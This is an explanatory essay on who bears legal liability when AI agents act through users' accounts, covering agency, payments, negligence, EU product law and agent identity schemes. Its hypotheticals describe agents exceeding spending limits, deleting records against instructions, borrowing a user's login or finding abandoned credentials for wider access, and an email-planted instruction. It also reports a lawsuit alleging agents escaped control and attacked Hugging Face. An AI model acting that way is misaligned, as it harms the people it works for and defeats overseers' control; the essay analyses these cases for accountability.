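If Alice had sent a human assistant to buy the chair, a court would apply the law of agency. The assistant would have *actual authority* to do what Alice's words and conduct had reasonably led the assistant to believe she wanted. A $900 order would clearly exceed that authority. Alice might still be bound by *apparent authority*, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for another and that belief can be traced to something the other person said or did. If Alice had told the shop that her assistant bought all her furniture, a private $200 limit would not protect her.

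Apparent authority fits poorly when an agent shops through Alice's session, because the retailer thinks it is dealing with Alice and so has no belief about a representative's authority. The retailer can argue more simply that contract law generally goes by what a party's conduct reasonably conveys, and that it received an order from Alice's account at a price it had advertised.

The result could change if the agent identified itself and presented a grant with a $200 limit. A retailer that read the grant could not reasonably believe the agent had permission to spend $900. So Alice has a legal reason, besides the clearer log, to prefer delegation to impersonation. She gets that protection only if the retailer receives the limit in a form its checkout system can verify.

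None of these rules was written for software. The *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* requires an agent to be a person who can hold rights and owe duties, and it classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu). The program therefore can't be Alice's agent in the legal sense, but the company behind it could be, if it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. A company that sells a general-purpose tool could well deny that it had agreed to this.

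A human assistant who orders a $900 chair for Alice without authority can be liable to the retailer for implicitly promising that the authority existed. The retailer can therefore pursue the assistant if Alice isn't bound. A program can't make such a promise or pay for breaking it, so if a court decides that Alice isn't bound by a program's order, the retailer bears the loss unless somebody can recover it from the developer. That gives a court another reason to treat the order as hers.

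*Ratification* may settle the matter before it reaches court. A person who learns of an unauthorised act and then approves it, in words or by conduct, is bound as if they had authorised it from the start. If Alice finds out about the chair, assembles it and uses it for a month, she has accepted the purchase. Agency law normally requires her to have known the important facts at the time, so an unread email receipt should not be enough. She also can't accept just part of the deal by keeping the chair and offering only $200 for it. Strictly, ratification applies to the act of another person, so with a software agent a court would have to reason by analogy or hold that Alice had accepted the retailer's terms by keeping the chair.

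### Mistakes by people and mistakes by programs

Section 10 of UETA has a consumer-friendly rule for errors, but it covers mistakes people make themselves. If Alice types "11" instead of "1" into the retailer's order form, and the site gives her no chance to check or correct the order, she can cancel it. She must tell the retailer promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. The parties can't waive this protection by contract.

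An error by her agent is different because the rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's program. Under the official comments, a mistake by a program is a system error, to which the ordinary law of mistake usually applies. To undo the contract under that law, a party who alone was mistaken generally needs more than the mistake itself, such as proof that the other side had reason to know of it. A $900 price for an office chair wouldn't alert the retailer to a mistake. Most retailers also display a confirmation page before they take payment. This page gives the buyer the chance section 10 requires to correct errors, even if the agent clicks through it in a quarter of a second.

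The leading foreign case shows how a court might decide what a party knew when programs made the trades on both sides. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused customers' accounts to buy ether from a trading firm's program at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the trading firm sued. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known when he wrote the software. He had set the extreme price as a fallback and had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known that something had gone badly wrong.

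The majority's method suited a program that always gave the same output for the same input, because such a program carries out choices its writer made earlier. It fits Alice's agent poorly, because nobody at the company that built the agent chose the chair, and Alice, who instructed it, had specifically ruled out the price.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can adopt in whole or in part. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional provision prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Under that provision, a retailer might not be able to hold Alice to an order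 from her account for 900 identical chairs, but it could probably hold her to an order for one expensive chair.

### The debit card

A user who is bound to the retailer may also be unable to get the money back from the bank. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, does not require a bank to refund every payment the consumer did not agree to.

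The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from an *unauthorised* transfer, meaning one that someone else initiated without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. If a thief steals Alice's card and spends $900, she loses at most $50, provided she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500, and she may lose more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days. Carelessness with the card, such as writing the PIN on it, doesn't raise these limits.

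A consumer loses this protection if she gave the card to the person who spent the money. The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom she "furnished" an access device, such as a card or a code, unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, she is "fully liable" even when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave. If Alice lends her brother her card to spend $200 and he spends $900, the bank doesn't have to refund any of it, even the $700 she never agreed to.

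The rule makes some sense between people, because Alice can choose whom to trust and can ask her brother for the money, while the bank can't hear what she tells him. But it was written with people in mind. Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, which does not include software.

That might seem to free Alice from the exclusion, but the same word appears in the definition she needs to satisfy, since an unauthorised transfer must come from "a person other than the consumer". A court could look at the $900 payment in two main ways:

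- The agent is a tool, so Alice initiated the transfer herself. It was not unauthorised, and she bears the loss.
- The company that runs the agent initiated the transfer. If Alice gave that company her card details, she furnished the access device and bears the loss until she tells the bank to stop.

Her best argument is that the company initiated the transfer without ever receiving an access device from her, as might happen if the agent found a card number in an old file on her laptop. The bank would reply that the agent was then acting as a program on her own machine, which leads back to the first reading. The regulation doesn't resolve this, but a regulator could reasonably write a rule that does.

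If the dispute reached court, the bank would have to prove that the transfer was authorised. Alice might help it do so, because to explain why her own device placed an order she didn't want, she would have to say that she had let an agent use her card. That admission supports either of the readings under which she pays. Even if the court didn't hold the admission against her, the bank could argue that she had benefited by receiving a $900 chair, unless she had sent it back.

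Telling the bank to stop is also harder when the agent is software. If Alice's brother has his own card on her account, the bank can tell his payments from hers. When a software agent uses her card number in her browser, its payments look like hers, so cancelling the card may be the only effective notice.

### The credit card

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Regulation E's definition is more generous to the consumer because it mentions only actual authority, but its exclusion for people who were given the card removes most of that advantage. Regulation Z's commentary also makes the cardholder liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given.

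Alice's case closely resembles *Martin v. American Express*, which an Alabama appeals court decided in 1978. A man lent his credit card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder said he had also written to American Express beforehand, asking it not to let the total exceed $1,000. The court held that he owed the full amount because he had given the associate the card voluntarily, so the associate's use was not unauthorised.

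The main advantage of a credit card is practical. The table compares what would happen with the $900 chair, assuming Alice had not told the bank or card issuer to refuse payments by the person or agent involved.

| Situation | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card and spends $900 | Alice loses at most $50 if she reports it quickly | Alice loses at most $50 |
| A human assistant with a $200 limit spends $900 | Alice bears the $900 | Alice bears the $900 |
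| An AI agent with a $200 limit spends $900 | Alice probably bears the $900 | Alice probably bears the $900 |
| While she disputes a billing error | The money has left her account, though the bank may have to credit it provisionally | She can withhold the disputed amount |

With a credit card, Alice can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. For some purchases, she can use the same defences against the card issuer that she has against the retailer. Those rights would help if the agent had ordered a leather chair and the retailer sent a plastic one, but they don't help much when the retailer delivered what the agent ordered. Her best option is probably to use the retailer's normal returns policy before the deadline.

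### Signed mandates

In most of these disputes, Alice has trouble proving that the limit was $200, and the retailer can truthfully say it never knew of a limit. Payment companies are working on signed records that would deal with both problems. In September 2025 Google, with more than 60 partners, announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which these records are called *mandates*.

AP2 as announced has one kind of mandate for purchases the user watches and another for those the user doesn't. If Alice is present, the retailer prepares a cart with the exact item and price, and she signs it. This cart mandate is good evidence that she agreed to that purchase. If she won't be there, she signs an intent mandate in advance with her conditions. A simplified one might contain the following:

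```
Intent mandate, signed with Alice's key
  Item:     one office chair
  Limit:    200 USD in total
  Expires:  Friday, 18:00
```

A third record, the payment mandate, goes to the card network and the bank. It shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, so a fraud team can treat the payment differently from one Alice made by hand.

With this intent mandate, the $900 order should fail before any money moves, because a participating retailer or payment provider can compare the order total with the mandate's limit. If the retailer accepted the order anyway, Alice would have her own signed statement that the agent lacked actual authority, and the retailer could hardly claim it reasonably believed otherwise. She would be in a much stronger position than if she had only a chat transcript on her laptop that the retailer had never seen.

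The mandate would help her less against the bank. A signed limit proves that the agent exceeded its authority, but under Regulation E a consumer who hands over an access device bears the loss even when whoever she gave it to exceeds that authority. A bank or card network could promise to refund payments that break a mandate, which would probably protect consumers sooner than a change in the regulation. Another option is to give the agent a payment token that doesn't work above $200. OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, use restricted tokens in a rival system, where each token can be limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time.

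A signature can also be used against the signer. If the agent drafts the mandate and Alice signs without noticing that the limit is $1,000, the retailer and the bank will have evidence that she authorised the $900 chair. A mandate for "a good office chair" with no price would be worse for her.

A mandate works only where the retailer asks for one. At an ordinary checkout, an agent that controls Alice's browser can still pay with the card the shop has on file.

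## Who is liable when the agent causes harm

A court can treat an agent's act as Alice's own and still make someone else pay for the damage. The question of whose act it was matters most when a retailer or bank wants to hold her to a contract or payment. Liability for harm depends on other facts, such as who was careless, who was working for whom, and whether the software was safe to sell.

Alice's agent deleted the records of three customers with open orders, against her company's written instructions. Suppose one of them was a bakery waiting for a new oven. Its order was deleted along with its record, so the oven never came and the bakery lost two weeks' trade.

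The bakery's easiest claim is for breach of contract, because Alice's company promised an oven by a certain date and didn't deliver it. The bakery generally doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, and it makes no difference whether Alice, a temp or an agent deleted the record. The company's best defence is any clause in the sales contract that excludes lost profits. If there is such a clause, or the company is bankrupt, the bakery has to try another claim or sue someone else. The table lists the main options under general American law, which varies from state to state.

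| Possible defendant | Legal route | What the injured party must prove | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, the account holder | Negligence | She used or supervised the agent carelessly, and this caused the loss | She did what her employer told her and had no reason to expect the deletion |
| Her employer | Liability for an employee's carelessness | Alice was careless in the course of her work | No employee was careless |
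| The deployer | Negligence in granting access or supervising the agent | It gave the agent too much access or checked it too little, and this caused the loss | Its precautions were reasonable |
| The developer | Product liability or negligence | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the loss | The customer's permissions or instructions caused it |
| The service that accepted the credential | Negligence, or its contract with the account holder | It ignored something that should have made it refuse the request | The credential was valid and the request looked like Alice's |

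The employer and the deployer are the same company here, but they would be different if the company had hired a contractor to run the agent. Most of these routes would be difficult for the bakery against anyone except Alice's company, because American courts are often reluctant to compensate someone for purely financial losses when they have no contract with the defendant.

### Carelessness in granting access

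Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to a California Legislature analysis, that state's law holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person was also at fault.

Nobody has to prevent every possible accident. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the usual reasoning into a formula:

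```
careless if  B < P × L
```

B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a database rule that blocks the deletion of customers with open orders would cost $800 of an engineer's time. If there is a 5% chance of a $60,000 loss without the rule, the expected loss is $3,000, and the company was careless to leave the rule out. Courts seldom do this calculation, and nobody would know that the chance was 5%. But the formula shows why the company's position is difficult, since it could have prevented the loss cheaply.

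Alice had no way to add the rule, but she could have asked the agent for a list of the records it was going to delete and spent an hour reading it. That would also have taken little effort, so she too may have been careless, unless her employer had told her she didn't need to check.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) compares this kind of claim to one against an employer that fails to train or supervise its staff. For the bakery, the best evidence would be the agent's permission settings, its instructions and any record of earlier trouble. A company whose agent nearly deleted an open order in March would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the same mistake in June. It also would not help the company to blame misconfigured permissions rather than AI, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, because the company was in charge of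 the permissions.

The service that accepted the credential has a strong defence when the agent impersonates Alice, because it had no sign that anything was wrong. The defence weakens as the service learns more. If a token names the agent and permits only reading, and the service lets it delete records anyway, the service has ignored a limit it was given. Some companies may prefer not to receive such details, because they could face a claim for ignoring them.

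### When an employee used the agent

An employer is liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*. The bakery would have to prove that Alice was careless and that clearing out duplicates was part of her job. The second is easy to prove because her manager asked her to do it. If she had been using the agent to tidy up the records of her own side business, the company could argue that it wasn't responsible.

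The rule works poorly if Alice was careful. Suppose she followed the company's procedure and checked a sample of the agent's choices, but it still deleted the bakery. If a temp had carelessly made the same deletion, the company would have been liable. Because an agent did it, the bakery has to identify someone who was careless, perhaps in the IT department or at the developer, and prove it. The company would therefore have reduced its legal exposure by using an agent instead of a temp.

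Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. An AI program has no intentions for a court to examine, so they would judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that use it to that standard.

Negligence law already judges people by their conduct, and meaning well is no excuse. Courts consider what someone actually had in mind mainly where a stricter rule would threaten human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to show that the speaker understood the fear the words would cause, partly to avoid scaring people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to today's programs, which have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

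On this approach, the bakery could argue that no reasonable clerk deletes a customer who is waiting for an oven. But it is unclear how the standard would apply to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than any clerk but occasionally makes a very strange one. For false statements by language models, Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. If a court took the same view of Alice's agent, the bakery would again have to prove that a person had been careless.

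### Air Canada's chatbot

Desai and Riedl describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case that began in 2022 when the airline's chatbot told a customer about a discount that wasn't available and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea.

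The defence would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because an airline is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers at the ticket desk. The decision has limited reach because it came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a wrong statement on the airline's own website. It doesn't settle who is liable when an agent does something its deployer had expressly forbidden. Desai and Riedl also point out that many chatbots only match keywords and don't use a language model.

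They also mention the head of an online business who responded more gracefully. When the AI he used for customer service quoted the wrong prices, he honoured those prices.

Making an agent a legal person would not help the bakery, because the agent has no money. Desai and Riedl worry that it could even shield the companies behind the software from liability. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons, but each acts through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and legal personhood would not provide one.

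*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also concludes that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or institutions without making the system a person. The law firm Jones Walker includes developers, deployers, integrators and users among those who could be liable. This list is much the same as the bakery's, so a court would still have to choose among the candidates.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

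The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars one version of Air Canada's argument. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, labor unions supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was at fault.

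AB 316 only stops the company from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself. If the bakery sued in California, it would still have to prove carelessness, a defect or some other ground for liability.

The company could instead argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. In practice the two arguments may sound alike, and lawyers will probably recast the first as the second. But foreseeability depends on evidence, and here the evidence is against the company. It had told the agent in writing never to delete customers with open orders, so it had clearly thought of the danger.

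Because the law applies to people who "used" an AI, it also restricts Alice's defence. If the bakery sued her, she couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but she could point to the IT department's settings or a flaw in the product. The law defines "artificial intelligence" but not "used". If her employer had run the agent under her login without involving her, she could argue that she never used it.

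### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive expressly counts software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text. But the 1985 directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction that closed this gap, and the EU published it in May 2026.

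An agent already on sale stays under the old directive, whose definition of a product doesn't mention software. The rules are less clear when a developer replaces the model behind an existing agent. A substantial modification restarts the new directive's ten-year limit on claims, but the text doesn't state whether such a change also brings an old product under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning, its foreseeable use with other products, and any cybersecurity requirements that apply to it.

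Suppose Alice has an agent on her home computer. She asks it to free up some space, and it permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. She would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives her some help:

- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its copy of the agent's logs. If the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
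- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update under its control.

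The rule on outsiders applies to the confused deputy problem. If a stranger plants a sentence in an email that makes the agent delete the photographs, and a defect in the agent also contributes, the stranger's part doesn't reduce what the developer owes Alice, although her own carelessness can.

The directive wouldn't help the bakery. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. The customer database is professional data. Alice couldn't use the directive to recover the price of a $900 chair either, because an unwanted purchase isn't an injury, property damage or data loss. Most of the harm that workplace agents do through employees' logins therefore falls outside the directive.

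A deployer can also become a manufacturer by developing an agent for its own use, or by substantially modifying someone else's agent outside the original maker's control and then putting it into service. A modification is substantial only if it meets the definition in safety law. Where there is no definition, it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker hadn't foreseen, and also increase the risk. Giving an ordinary office agent access to a customer database probably isn't a substantial modification.

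### What the supplier's terms can change

Suppose Alice's company pays $30 a month for the agent, under terms that make the company responsible for everything the agent does and limit the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If the company pays the bakery $60,000 and then sues the supplier, it may recover no more than $360. The terms might also require the company to reimburse the supplier if the bakery sues the supplier first.

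The bakery never agreed to those terms, so they generally can't take away its claims. In practice, the terms determine who bears the loss once the injured party has been paid, without any inquiry into who caused the harm. A small customer is unlikely to negotiate better ones. A shop can use its own terms in a similar way, as Amazon does with terms that apply to customers who use an agent on its site.

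A supplier may also warn customers in its terms that the agent makes mistakes and needs supervision. Ayres and Balkin note that in ordinary product cases a warning doesn't excuse careless design. Under the EU directive, a developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so Alice could claim compensation for her photographs regardless of the terms she had accepted. Her company doesn't have this protection because it isn't a natural person.

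### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

California wants a court order that would change how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) adds "monetary damages", but the complaint's title page, which lists civil penalties and court orders, doesn't mention damages. The case is therefore unlikely to decide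 whether a developer must compensate a company that its agents attack.

The lawsuit may help settle what a developer should have foreseen. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the company has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove this, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the attack, which is the main argument AB 316 leaves open to developers.

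OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. This reply might help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the danger look well known.

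OpenAI built and ran the agents itself, so there was no customer to share the blame. The result may have little bearing on a developer whose customer chose the permissions and supplied an employee's login.

Two other suits rely more directly on product law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's claims include negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a private suit in San Francisco, alleges defective design and failure to warn. If the courts accept that ChatGPT is a product under product law, lawyers will cite the rulings in cases about agents.

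### Who ought to bear the loss

Now suppose Alice's employer requires all staff to let the company's agent work through their logins overnight. The IT department sets the agent's permissions, and Alice can neither change them nor see what the agent is doing. One night the agent deletes the bakery, and the log shows "user=alice".

Some people would make whoever was in control bear the loss, which fits the common view that people should answer for what they can direct. But several parties had some control. The employer chose the agent, its task and its access, and the developer shaped how it interprets instructions. Alice controlled almost nothing, but a careless application of the principle might still make her liable because the account was hers, and having an account looks like control.

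Another answer is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This encourages precautions where they do the most good. It would have taken the employer a day to block deletions of open orders. But if the agent often ignores written instructions, the developer could fix the problem once for thousands of customers, and making each of them build a separate defence would be wasteful. The rule is hard to apply because a court has to work out afterwards what each party could have done, and the developer has most of the evidence.

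A third approach assigns liability to whoever can afford to pay for the loss or insure against it. It protects the bakery best, and it makes some sense when nobody was clearly at fault. But if developers had to pay for every loss because they are rich, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover losses caused by careless ones. The richest party also changes from case to case, since a bank's agent might be supplied by a start-up with six employees.

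None of these principles, sensibly applied, makes Alice pay. They differ only in how they divide the loss between her employer and the developer. The most workable arrangement is for the employer to pay the bakery and then recover from the developer whatever share of the loss a design fault caused. The bakery knows who its supplier is but has no practical way to investigate an AI model. The employer has the logs and a contract with the developer, though the $360 limit means that contract may be worth little.

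Ayres and Balkin's approach gives much the same result. The employer would owe the bakery the same care as if a person had done the work, and the developer would be liable for an unreasonably risky design. They also expect people who use AI to take reasonable care, for example by checking a model's output before publishing it. But Alice had nothing to check, so it is hard to see what more she could reasonably have done.

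Desai and Riedl are less interested in dividing liability, and use agency law as a guide to what software should prevent. In Alice's case, they would probably want the agent to reach the database through an interface that offers only the operations it needs. They also argue that developers should train agents to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from computer science's account of agents. An agent that works for the employer under Alice's name raises a question about loyalty, because a record that protects the company may incriminate her.

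Even if the law never makes Alice pay damages, she may become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on "human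 error".

Elish argues that the focus on the operators hid the people who had designed the controls and run the plant, but doesn't claim that the operators were blameless. The article examines a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. Still, Alice's situation looks worse than the operators' in one respect. She is named in the log even though she was asleep, whereas they had at least touched the controls.

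Alice has some legal protection from having to pay for the harm. Injured people usually sue the employer, which has more money, and section 2802 of California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur by doing their jobs or following orders. But a manager who reads "user=alice" in an incident report can still give her a bad review, and in most of the United States an employer can fire someone without proving they were at fault.

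## Do separate identities for agents improve accountability?

If the log entry for the deleted bakery had read "records-agent-7", Alice's manager would have had no reason to start with her. It is less certain that anyone else would have had to answer for it. NIST recommends that agents get identifiers and credentials of their own because shared credentials create accountability gaps. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

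1. A separate identity shows that an agent acted.
2. It narrows the search to a particular agent and a particular run.
3. It leads to a sponsor who must answer.
4. That person can change what happens next.

If all four conditions hold, a company that gives its agents their own identities has made somebody more accountable. If only the first two hold, the company has better attribution, which helps an investigator but doesn't oblige anyone to explain or repair anything.

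### Showing that an agent acted

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early and detailed proposal for agent identities in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's incidents and repairs. Their ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes, such as the deployer's name, safety test results or a link to earlier incidents.

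Before relying on an agent's ID, the recipient needs to know at least that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed issuer created it, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the issuer is trustworthy. Encryption and digital signatures address the first two. An attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to what the agent sends. They leave open how the recipient can tell whether to trust the issuer.

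If these checks fail, an ID can harm an innocent user. An attacker's agent could, for example, send spam under the ID of that user's agent, and the user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

With those precautions, a log entry under an agent's own identity shows that an agent acted, but an agent may also be behind entries under a person's name. A company that forgets this may end up worse informed than it was before it introduced separate identities. Suppose Alice's company gives the records agent its own account, with permission to read records and mark duplicates. The agent reports that it isn't allowed to delete anything. Alice's manager wants the job finished by Friday, so Alice lets the agent use her browser session. The log now lists thousands of reads under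 "records-agent-7" and the agent's 412 deletions under "alice".

An auditor who knows that the company gives its agents separate identities would naturally conclude from this entry that Alice made the deletions by hand. If agents at the company were known to borrow logins, an auditor would at least doubt this.

The company can make this less likely by giving Alice a quick way to request wider permission for the agent, so that lending her session is no longer the easiest way to finish the job. It can also block the agent's software from reaching her browser. But the agent could also get credentials without Alice's help. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find abandoned credentials and use them to get more access. The first premise is therefore sound for actions that appear under the agent's name, but it doesn't cover actions the agent takes under other identities.

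### Narrowing the search to one run

The name "records-agent-7" may cover hundreds of runs. Chan and colleagues want IDs to identify what they call an *instance*, roughly one user's continuous session with one AI system. Their suggested identifier has a part for the system and a part for the session:

```
records-agent-v3:session-20417
```

They also explain when the identifier should change. If a user reloads a saved session, the deployer should keep the old identifier, because earlier incidents may help explain what the agent does next. If the user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch should get its own identifier with a link to the original. If the deployer changes the underlying model, it should also change the first part of the identifier.

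The links matter most when one agent starts others. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent run a telephone scam through several helper agents, some hosted by different companies. The telephone company records each helper's ID with the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could probably trace the same user through network addresses, so the IDs might only save time, and that a scammer could avoid them by using a host that doesn't issue any.

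Even a carefully designed ID doesn't fully describe what was running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that an operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the model. They propose tying the identity to a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with its earlier record. These checks might expose a replaced model but not an edited instruction, so an investigator would still need the transcript.

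One objection is that session-level identities multiply too quickly for anyone to review. If a company's agents run 50 jobs a day and start 20 helpers for each, the helpers alone would need 1,000 new identities a day. Many companies already struggle to complete quarterly account reviews for their human staff. With these agents, each review would also have to cover about 90,000 identities, nearly all for programs that no longer exist.

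A person can review the template that helper agents start from, including its permissions and time limit, instead of reviewing each helper. Each helper's identity can expire when its job ends, but the record of which agent started which helper must be kept for as long as an investigation might need it. This works as long as the record has no missing links, but a user can break a link by copying text from one session into a new one. Chan and colleagues note that catching this might require the deployer to compare the contents of a user's sessions, which they would reserve for high-stakes work.

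So a separate identity makes the second premise true only if each run has its own identifier and someone keeps the records that identifier points to.

### Finding a sponsor who must answer

An agent's identity has a sponsor only if somebody appoints one. Chan and colleagues would normally link an ID to the deployer, and would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings such as work on critical infrastructure. The deployer's name may be enough for a customer with a complaint, but it isn't enough for people inside Alice's company, who already know which company deployed the agent.

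*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing the identities of AI systems, treats the agent's unique identifier and the "designated human accountability owner" as separate requirements. It asks that the owner be accountable in substance, and calls the danger of accountability in form only "human oversight nominalism". After an incident, the company would also have to identify which governance failures contributed, and assign accountability at the right level of the organisation as well as to the owner.

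It is easy to put a name in a register. To be more than a name, a sponsor would need to do at least the following:

- know what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and who gives it work;
- approve any increase in its permissions, and remove the ones it no longer needs;
- receive its alerts and complaints about it, and have a deputy who receives them at night;
- be able to suspend it without asking anyone;
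- explain its actions after an incident, with access to its transcripts;
- hand all of this to a named successor before leaving.

These duties take time, and a company that makes one head of operations the sponsor of 300 agents has not allowed for it. Spending ten minutes on each agent every quarter would take 50 hours a quarter. The sponsor will probably approve every renewal without looking, the same habit that makes approval prompts weak evidence.

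Microsoft's directory for agents, Entra Agent ID, records an agent's *sponsors* separately from its *owners*. In the version that Microsoft previewed in late 2025, owners manage the agent's settings and credentials, while sponsors answer for its business purpose and decide whether it should continue. Administrators create agent identities from a shared template called a blueprint. A policy for the blueprint can cover every identity made from it, which avoids the need to review thousands of short-lived agents one by one.

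Microsoft also allows sponsorship to pass automatically to a sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves their company. This improves on the old service accounts whose creators left years ago, because the directory always has a current employee to contact. But the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent, so the company should require the manager to confirm the role, and should suspend the agent if nobody does so within a few weeks.

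Splitting responsibility for an agent between an owner and a sponsor can also make it harder to decide who is accountable. If records-agent-7 deletes the bakery's record, its owner can say that the sponsor wanted the duplicates removed, and its sponsor can say that the owner set the permissions. Both may be right. A directory can at least give the investigator the names of both people to question, while a log entry of "user=alice" identifies only Alice, who didn't make the decision.

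### Changing what happens next

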